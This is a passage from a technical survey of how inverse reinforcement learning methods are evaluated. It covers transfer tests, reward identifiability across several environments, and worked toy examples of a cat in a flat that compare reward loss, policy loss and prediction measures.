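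The highway experiment shows more clearly why a second environment matters. With yes-or-no features and simulated demonstrations, GPIRL was only modestly better than the other methods on the training highway but much better on new ones. A researcher who looked only at the training scores would have concluded that the methods had learned almost equally good rewards.

Levine and colleagues say the difference arose because the other methods found a reasonable reward but expressed it through the wrong features. Suppose a training highway has three police vehicles, each equally likely to be a car or a motorcycle. On a quarter of such highways, all three are the same type. If all three are motorcycles and the highway has no other motorcycles, penalising speeding near motorcycles leads to the same driving as penalising speeding near the police. On another highway, with police cars and civilian motorcycles,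 the two rewards lead to different driving.

Distance features can also mislead a learner because, in a fixed layout, the distances to several objects can identify a particular square. The learner can then attach rewards to particular squares without discovering what makes them good. With 12 colours on a 32 by 32 grid, there are 768 yes-or-no features for 1,024 squares, which is plenty for this to happen. Once the objects move, the same distances identify different squares.

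The methods ranked similarly on human demonstrations. GPIRL did about as well with these as with simulated ones, which is useful evidence because the simulated experts chose actions using the same model that GPIRL assumes. According to the poster, the baseline for human data was a partly random driver following the true reward, so a loss of zero would mean matching that driver, not driving perfectly.

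The size of GPIRL's advantage depends on the choice of true rewards. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that they chose tasks that would be hard for methods based on weighted sums, and they expected maximum entropy to do about as well as GPIRL given suitable features. The experiments therefore show that GPIRL can learn rewards that are hard to capture with a weighted sum of the supplied features, but not how often real experts follow such rewards.

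### New layouts with the same rules

In objectworld, the new environments differed from the old ones only in where the objects were placed. The grid size, the number of colours and the effect of each action stayed the same. The test therefore leaves open Ramachandran and Amir's question about changed transition probabilities.

Changing those probabilities could expose other errors. Suppose a learner identifies the bad squares but underestimates their penalty by a factor of ten. When the squares are easy to walk around, its route may match the expert's. If the ground became more slippery, passing close to a bad square would be riskier, and the expert might take a long detour that the learner would not. New layouts from the same generator will sometimes create such a choice by chance, but when those layouts are rare, an average over all layouts can hide a serious error in them.

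The learners also had every feature they needed, in both the old and the new environments. If the police had started using unmarked cars, the distance to a police vehicle would no longer have been available, and a driver following the learned reward could not have known where to slow down.

Fu, Luo and Levine later developed adversarial inverse reinforcement learning to handle changes in dynamics. They described performance in the training environment as the traditional way to evaluate a reward, and reported that their method greatly outperformed earlier ones when the dynamics changed. Gleave and colleagues' maze results show that such success isn't guaranteed.

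### Choosing environments to reveal the reward

New environments can also help researchers learn the reward. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh let the observer choose the environments in which to watch an optimal expert. If the observer can set any transition probabilities on a fixed set of states and actions, a logarithmic number of experiments can recover the reward as fully as behaviour allows.

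A gamble for the cat shows how this is possible. Suppose the observer knows that the kitchen is the best room and the bedroom the worst, and sets their rewards at 1 and 0. The hall's reward, h, lies between them. The observer rebuilds the flat so that a cat in the hall can either stay there for good or take a gamble, which puts it in the kitchen for good with probability p and in the bedroom for good otherwise. With γ at 0.9, staying is worth 10h and gambling is worth h + 9p, so the cat gambles exactly when p is greater than h. If it gambles at p = 0.5, h is less than 0.5, and the observer can try p = 0.25 next. Each choice halves the range of possible values for h, so ten choices narrow it to a width of about 0.001.

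Setting the two end rooms at 1 and 0 was a convention, and an observer cannot learn the reward's scale or the constant added to it from any experiment of this kind. A larger practical problem is that few observers can redesign the environment so freely. Amin and Singh also considered an observer who must choose from a fixed list of environments, and showed that choosing the most informative one at each step is close to the best strategy.

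#### When two environments are enough

Rolland and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in inverse reinforcement learning*, sharpened Cao and colleagues' result that two environments can determine the reward up to a constant. For experts whose choices are partly random, they gave a necessary and sufficient condition that a computer can check from the transition probabilities. The experts must share a reward but may act in different environments or have different discount factors.

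The condition follows from potential-based shaping, which no observer can detect in a single environment. For a change D in the reward to remain undetectable in two environments with the same discount factor, there must be potentials Φ₁ and Φ₂ such that, for every state and action,

D(s, a) = γE₁[Φ₁(s′)] − Φ₁(s) = γE₂[Φ₂(s′)] − Φ₂(s).

E₁ and E₂ are averages over the next state in the first and second environments. If the only solutions are constant potentials, observing behavior in both environments determines the reward up to a constant. Any other solution describes a remaining ambiguity.

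In the cat's flat, whether two environments are enough to detect a change in the reward depends on which two are used. If the reward depends on the direction the cat heads as well as on its room, shaping it with a potential of 1 in the bedroom and 0 elsewhere subtracts 0.1 for staying in the bedroom and 1 for setting off for the hall, and adds 0.9 for heading from the hall to the bedroom. Watching the cat with the kitchen door open and then shut can't reveal this change, because the door doesn't affect any of those moves. Shutting the bedroom door does reveal it, because a cat in the bedroom then stays there whichever way it heads, and the shaped reward makes it prefer one direction when the original reward gave it no preference.

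Watching the cat with both doors of the flat open, and then with both shut, would remove all the ambiguity except a constant. The observer would have to place the cat in each room, since it might never visit some of them otherwise. These results also assume that the observer knows the expert's exact choice probabilities, which in practice requires a great many demonstrations. Rolland and colleagues also found conditions under which data from several experts are enough to plan well in a particular new environment, even though part of the reward remains unknown.

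### How much more data can help

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, bound the value lost in a new environment when the number of demonstrations is limited. Their bound is the sum of two terms. The first shrinks in proportion to the number of demonstrations, apart from logarithmic factors. The second depends on how much the new environment relies on parts of the reward that none of the training environments can reveal, so more demonstrations in the same environments don't reduce it.

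Their algorithm first observes the expert in each available environment, then focuses on whichever one should add the most information. They tested it on random decision problems with 20 states and five actions. Unlike in objectworld, the states and their rewards stayed the same while the transition probabilities changed, so the experiment directly tested the question Ramachandran and Amir had raised.

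Villin and colleagues measured the worst loss over 1,000 unseen environments after 100 demonstrations. In one set of ten training environments, rewards transferred equally poorly between all pairs. In the other set, some environments were much more isolated than others. The table gives the losses multiplied by 100.

| Method | Training environments used | Equally different set | Mixed set |
|---|---|---|---|
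| Reward, most informative environment each time | Up to 10 | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Reward, each environment in turn | 10 | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward, one environment | 1 | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Copied policy | 1 | 15.05 | 20.01 |

With only one training environment, copying the policy worked better than inferring a reward, an exception to the claim that rewards transfer better than policies. The reward became much more useful when the learner had seen the expert in several different environments. When the ten environments all revealed the same information about the reward, the methods performed about equally well, and the choice of environment made no difference. Transfer between such similar environments would be a weak test of the reward.

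These experiments also relied on the learner knowing how random the expert was. Villin and colleagues show that a wrong assumption about this adds an error proportional to how far the expert's behaviour differs from what was assumed. They leave larger problems, which require approximation, to future work.

In a second experiment, they offered the learner 100 small mazes with three possible goals and randomly placed walls. When it picked the most informative maze from the start, it did as well after 20 demonstrations as a learner that took the mazes in turn after 100. It often picked mazes in which walls blocked every goal. An expert in such a maze wanders at random, which shows that all the squares it can reach are worth the same.

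## What the tests share and where they disagree

The main experiments from 2000 to 2011 measured different things in different places, so a perfect score would have proved something different in each.

| Experiment | Did the researchers know the true reward? | What they measured | Test environment | What a perfect score would prove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small grid, mountain car and continuous grid, 2000 | Yes | Match between reward plots; in the continuous grid, also actions and value | Same as in training | The method found this particular reward |
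| 128 by 128 gridworld, 2004 | Yes | Learner's value as a share of the expert's | Same | The learner does as well as the expert in this grid |
| Five driving styles, 2004 | No | Videos and feature expectations | Same highway, new traffic | The learner does as well as the driver under any reward built from these features |
| Fast and bad drivers, 2007 | Only the signs of the weights | Speed, collisions and trips off-road | Same highway, new traffic | The learner beats the expert under every reward with those signs |
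| Random decision problems, 2007 | Yes | Reward loss and policy loss | Same | No reward loss: the method found the reward. No policy loss: the policy is optimal here |
| 10 by 10 grid and sailing, 2007 | Yes | Action disagreement | Same | The learner acts as the expert does in the states counted |
| Taxi routes, 2008 | No | Overlap with real routes and their log probability | Same roads, new trips | The model predicts these drivers' routes |
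| Parse trees, 2009 | No | F1 on unseen sentences | Same grammar, new sentences | The parser draws the annotators' trees |
| Objectworld and highway, 2011 | Yes | Policy loss | Same, then new layouts | Planning with the reward is optimal in the layouts tried |

Only a reward loss of zero or a perfect match between reward plots would show that a method had found the true reward. Researchers could run these two tests only because they had written that reward themselves. The other tests measure behaviour, and more than one reward can lead to a perfect score on them.

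### Four rewards for one cat

This example uses the cat's flat again, but with a discount factor of 0.5. The true reward is 1 in the kitchen and 0 in the bedroom and hall. The expert always heads for the kitchen, a policy worth 0.5 from the bedroom, 1 from the hall and 2 from the kitchen.

Suppose four methods return four different rewards. The table lists each reward in the order bedroom, hall, kitchen. Policy loss is the value lost, summed over the three rooms. The last column gives the probability of the expert's three moves, one from each room, under Ramachandran and Amir's formula with α = 1.

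| Reward | Reward loss | Policy loss | Wrong actions | Probability of the expert's moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward: 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 3 | 0.24 |
| Tenfold reward: 0, 0, 10 | 9 | 0 | 0 of 3 | 0.92 |
| Bedroom reward: 0.6, 0, 0.5 | 0.78 | 1.5 | 2 of 3 | 0.11 |
| Hall reward: 0, 0.9, 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 of 3 | 0.20 |
| Zero reward: 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 to 2.5 | 0 to 3 of 3 | 0.13 |

Of the four, the bedroom reward has the lowest reward loss, although it sends the cat to the wrong room. Under this reward, staying in the bedroom is worth 0.6 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 1.2 and staying in the kitchen is worth 1, so a cat in the hall turns towards the bedroom. A cat that starts in the bedroom or the hall then collects nothing under the true reward, losing 0.5 and 1 respectively, or 1.5 in total. A cat that tossed a coin in every room would also lose 1.5. The tenfold reward has by far the worst reward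 loss, yet it expresses the cat's preferences perfectly.

The hall reward makes the hall nearly as attractive as the kitchen, but this error doesn't change the cat's behavior in this flat. Policy loss and action disagreement are both zero. The feature expectations also match, because under either reward a cat that starts in the hall spends one step there and the rest of its time in the kitchen.

The zero reward has no definite policy loss, because it makes every action equally good. The loss is 0 if the planner always breaks ties towards the kitchen, 2.5 if it always breaks them towards the bedroom, and 1.5 if it chooses left or right with equal probability. Many planning programs take the first of several equally good actions, so the loss could depend on the order in which a programmer listed "left" and "right".

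#### Rescaling and prediction

Multiplying the reward by ten doesn't change which policy is optimal, but it does change the predicted probabilities. Under the true reward, heading for the kitchen from the hall is worth 1 and heading for the bedroom is worth 0.25. With α at 1, the probability of heading for the kitchen is

1 / (1 + exp(−0.75)) = 0.68.

The tenfold reward increases the difference from 0.75 to 7.5 and the probability of the correct move to 0.9994. It therefore predicts the cat's moves better than the true reward does if the cat never errs. It would do much worse if the cat took a wrong turn in the hall, because it gives that move a probability of 0.0006, compared with 0.32 under the true reward.

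Of the four rewards, the bedroom reward therefore ranks best by reward loss but worst by the probability of the expert's moves, behind even the zero reward. The tenfold reward ranks worst on the first measure and best on the second.

#### Changing the flat

Now suppose the cat gains a third action, staying where it is, and half of its attempts to go from the hall to the kitchen land it in the bedroom instead. Under the true reward, the cat should still try for the kitchen, which is now worth 0.29 from the bedroom and 0.57 from the hall.

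A cat with the hall reward instead stays in the hall, because staying is worth 0.9 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 1.8, while trying for the kitchen and then settling for the hall if that fails is worth 1.63. It never reaches the kitchen from either of the other rooms, so it loses 0.29 + 0.57 = 0.86 under the true reward. The bedroom reward also loses 0.86, so this transfer test can't distinguish a reward that failed in the original flat from one that scored perfectly there. The tenfold reward still loses nothing.

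Neither change alone would have exposed the hall reward. If the cat could stay put but every move succeeded, going to the kitchen would be worth 1.9, more than the 1.8 for staying in the hall. If moves could fail but the cat couldn't stay put, trying to reach the kitchen would still be its best choice.

Even with both changes, the test misses smaller errors. If a method assigns a reward of 1 to the kitchen and 0 to the bedroom, the cat stays in the hall only if the hall's reward is more than two-thirds. Rewards of 0 for the bedroom, 0.6 for the hall and 1 for the kitchen would therefore cause no loss in either flat.

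### What the experiments took for granted

#### The right features

Most experimenters built the true reward from features they also gave the learner, so the learner could always represent it. Neu and Szepesvári departed from this setup in one condition by adding noise to the features. Levine and colleagues used rewards that no weighted sum of the supplied features could express, although they still gave the learner every distance it needed to represent them.

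The small grid in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* and Ramachandran and Amir's random problems gave every state its own reward, so no features had to be chosen. Rewards still could not depend on the action. Ramachandran and Amir explain that they made this restriction because observers usually have little information about the value of actions, and to avoid overfitting. The restriction also limits potential-based shaping.

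In the taxi and parsing studies, nobody could know whether the features covered everything that mattered to the drivers or annotators. Any omissions would have lowered the prediction scores, but nobody can tell from the scores by how much.

#### A known environment

None of the experiments in the table tested a learner with a wrong model of its environment. Neu and Szepesvári note that a learner could estimate the transition probabilities from samples unrelated to the expert's, but they assume the probabilities are known.

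The observer also has to know how far ahead the expert looks. Suppose a cat values the bedroom at 0.7, the hall at 0 and the kitchen at 1, and has a discount factor of 0.5. If it starts in the bedroom it stays there, because staying is worth 1.4 and going through the hall to the kitchen is worth 1.2. An observer who knows the hall is worth nothing but wrongly assumes a discount factor of 0.9 will conclude that the bedroom is worth at least 0.9 times as much as the kitchen. Watching the cat for longer wouldn't correct the mistake.

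Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that this problem is general. They study three standard models of the expert: one that always acts optimally, one that follows Ramachandran and Amir's formula, and one based on maximum causal entropy. If the learner has the wrong discount factor or transition probabilities, none of these models guarantees a reward with the right optimal policies. (The proofs allow the reward to depend on the next state, which gives the learner more room for error than a state-only reward does.)

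#### Experts close to optimal

The simulated experts in the 2000 and 2004 papers were optimal, as were Neu and Szepesvári's. Ramachandran and Amir's were slightly suboptimal. Levine and colleagues' simulated experts made mistakes, but of the kind their learner assumed. Syed and Schapire's experts were bad drivers, much further from optimal, but the aim was to improve on the expert rather than infer its reward.

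How much an imperfect expert matters depends on the learner's assumptions. Skalse and Abate prove that a method that assumes an optimal expert is not robust to any other kind. With unlimited data, a method based on Ramachandran and Amir's formula will still find a reward with the right optimal policies, as long as the expert takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. But if the recovered reward also has to rank the remaining policies correctly, the formula must describe the expert correctly except for the value of α.

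People are unlikely to meet the stricter condition. All three standard models assume a constant discount factor, but Skalse and Abate cite behavioural studies in which people's discounting was closer to hyperbolic, meaning that a short delay matters much more to them now than the same delay in the distant future. The experiments with simulated experts are therefore weak evidence of how well the methods would work with people.

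#### True rewards chosen by the experimenter

The experimenters also chose what the simulated experts wanted, and each choice, from sparse rewards to Gaussian draws, suited some methods better than others.

Only tests on real human behaviour remove this influence, but in those tests the researchers don't know the true reward. Levine and colleagues' test with a human driver was a compromise, because the driver made real mistakes but the experimenters still chose the goal.

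### What the data leave open and what the user needs

The measures disagree partly because they suit different uses of a reward. Skalse and colleagues introduced a framework that makes this precise, and Skalse and Abate developed it further. Let f(R) be the data that an expert with reward R would produce, and let g(R) be whatever the user wants to work out from the reward, such as the best policy. The data are sufficient for that use if, for every pair of rewards,

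f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

Even with unlimited observations, an observer can't distinguish two rewards that have the same f. This ambiguity is tolerable if the rewards also have the same g, because then the difference between them doesn't matter to the user. The condition requires that any two rewards with the same f also have the same g.

The true, tenfold and hall rewards all have the same f in the flat because they all send the cat to the kitchen. They also have the same g if the user wants the best policy for that flat, so the ambiguity is harmless. If the user wants the best policy for the changed flat, the hall reward has a different g, and the data are no longer sufficient.

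The zero reward is a special case that has a different f if the expert takes every optimal action at least some of the time. Skalse and Abate prove that, without that assumption, the expert's behaviour doesn't reveal even which policies are optimal.

#### Working in the same environment

Policy loss in the expert's environment is a sufficient test for an apprentice that will work there, as Abbeel and Ng intended. Action disagreement is also sufficient if the expert is optimal and the count covers every state, but it is stricter than necessary. Held-out prediction is sufficient if the goal is only to predict the same people's choices in the same setting.

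Some users need to compare policies that are not optimal. The true reward makes staying in the bedroom and pacing between the bedroom and hall equally worthless, while the hall reward ranks pacing higher. The cat's optimal behaviour doesn't show which reward is right. Skalse and Abate prove that any environment with more than one state or more than two actions has pairs of rewards that share the same optimal policies but rank the other policies differently.

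An expert that makes mistakes can reveal more about its reward. If the cat follows Ramachandran and Amir's formula with α at 1, it steps out of the kitchen 38 per cent of the time under the true reward and 49 per cent of the time under the hall reward, so someone who watched it enough times could tell the two rewards apart. Skalse and Abate prove that such behaviour determines the ranking of all policies in the same environment, provided that the formula is right and α is known. In that setting, a large STARC distance between the true and recovered rewards would point to too little data or a faulty method, since reward ambiguity could not explain it.

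#### Working somewhere else

Transfer requires much more, because a recovered reward may fit the behaviour only in the environment where the expert acted. Skalse and Abate prove a strong version of this for rewards that can depend on the next state. In the original flat, a cat that heads for the kitchen from the hall always gets there. A method could therefore assign any reward, even 1,000, to heading for the kitchen and landing in the bedroom, and still fit the behaviour perfectly. If half the attempts in a new flat end in the bedroom, that arbitrary number counts towards the expected reward of every attempt. Even a slight change in the transition probabilities removes any guarantee that the reward will transfer, and two rewards that fit the same behaviour can be as far apart in the new environment as the STARC distance allows.

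State-only rewards can't hide errors this way, because the reward for being in a room is the same however the cat got there. They can still fail after a change, as the hall reward shows. Researchers who plan to use a reward elsewhere therefore need to test it under the changes they expect, or observe the expert in several environments that differ enough to reveal the expert's reward.

### Putting a number on the ambiguity

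The framework classifies data only as sufficient or insufficient. Data are insufficient if two rewards that fit the behaviour lead to different policies, whether the difference barely affects the result or ruins it. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, instead measure how much worse the result can be.

They start with the feasible set, which contains every reward consistent with the data. The user then chooses an output x, such as a policy, and a loss L(r, x), which is the cost of choosing x if r is the true reward. Their method picks the output with the smallest worst-case loss:

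min over x of [max over feasible r of L(r, x)].

Several early measures reappear here as losses for different uses. For imitation, the loss is the difference in value between the learner's policy and the expert's. For planning in a new environment, it is the value lost in that environment, which a transfer test measures. For someone who wants the reward itself, it can be reward loss.

The changed flat shows how this works. Suppose the observer knows that the bedroom is worth 0 and the kitchen 1, but only that the hall is worth something between 0 and 1. A cat that starts in the hall and stays there could lose 0.57, if the hall turns out to be worth nothing. A cat that keeps trying for the kitchen could lose at most 0.29, if the hall turns out to be worth as much as the kitchen. Trying is therefore the safer plan, although the observer still doesn't know the hall's reward. (Choosing between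 the plans at random, with a two-thirds chance of trying, would reduce the worst expected loss to 0.19.)

Lazzati and Metelli contrast this with the usual practice of picking one feasible reward and treating it as the true one. If a method happened to return the hall reward, the resulting plan would be for the cat to stay, with no warning that this could lose 0.57.

Their own experiment uses a three-lane road with a ball, a square and a triangle on it. A simulated person called Alice values these at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The method must estimate how much more she would gain from always steering right than always steering left, and the correct answer is 0.39. As information about her preferences, the method receives one set of demonstrations, two comparisons between policies and three comparisons between trajectories.

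The feasible rewards give answers from −0.62 to 1.02. The method returns the midpoint, 0.20, which can be wrong by at most 0.82, while an arbitrary feasible reward could be wrong by as much as 1.64. The midpoint is quite close to the truth, but the range is more informative. It includes both positive and negative numbers, so the six pieces of information aren't even enough to tell which way Alice would rather steer.

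Researchers can calculate a range like this without knowing the true reward, so they could also use it with human data. Its guarantee holds only if the feasible set contains the true reward, which again depends on having the right features and the right model of the expert. In this experiment, the researchers chose Alice's reward, gave the method the relevant features, and used exact transition probabilities and policies, much as earlier researchers had.

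### A gridworld study that left out two scores

econirl's *Gridworld navigation* (June 2026), which accompanies a software package, compares 12 methods from machine learning and economics on an 8 by 8 grid but, unusually, does not score the rewards they recover. In each of three repetitions, 500 simulated agents start in the same corner and take 20 steps. The true reward has a small penalty for each step, a large bonus for reaching the goal, and a small penalty that grows with distance from the goal.

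The study reports the distance between each method's choice probabilities and the true ones, where 0 is a perfect match. Two methods from economics scored 0.0004. Copying the agents' choices scored 0.13, a maximum causal entropy method 0.36 and adversarial inverse reinforcement learning 0.62. The study doesn't report errors in the reward weights or the loss from using the rewards in a changed environment, because the agents' choices don't identify the three weights separately. Even a nearly perfect score for behaviour therefore doesn't show that a method found the reward.

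econirl explains that the step and distance penalties are the same for every action in a given square, so they cancel out of the choice probabilities. This is true of the immediate reward, but the agents also look ahead. A step towards the goal leads to squares with a smaller distance penalty, which makes that step more attractive, just as the cat's choices depend on a reward attached only to rooms. The effect is faint, because each square nearer the goal saves only about 0.006 per step, compared with a bonus of 10 for reaching it.

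The other two weights, the step penalty and the goal bonus, are still ambiguous, because a larger penalty with a suitably smaller bonus produces exactly the same choices. An error score for those weights would therefore partly reflect which of the equivalent pairs each method happened to pick.

The case for omitting the transfer score is weaker, because a transfer test doesn't need a unique reward. econirl calls transferring an unidentified reward "not a meaningful exercise", and a single score could indeed credit a lucky choice among rewards that fit equally well. But the hall reward's loss of 0.86 in the changed flat was real. Reporting the best and worst transfer losses among the rewards that fit, in the spirit of Lazzati and Metelli, would have avoided crediting luck and shown how much the ambiguity affected transfer.
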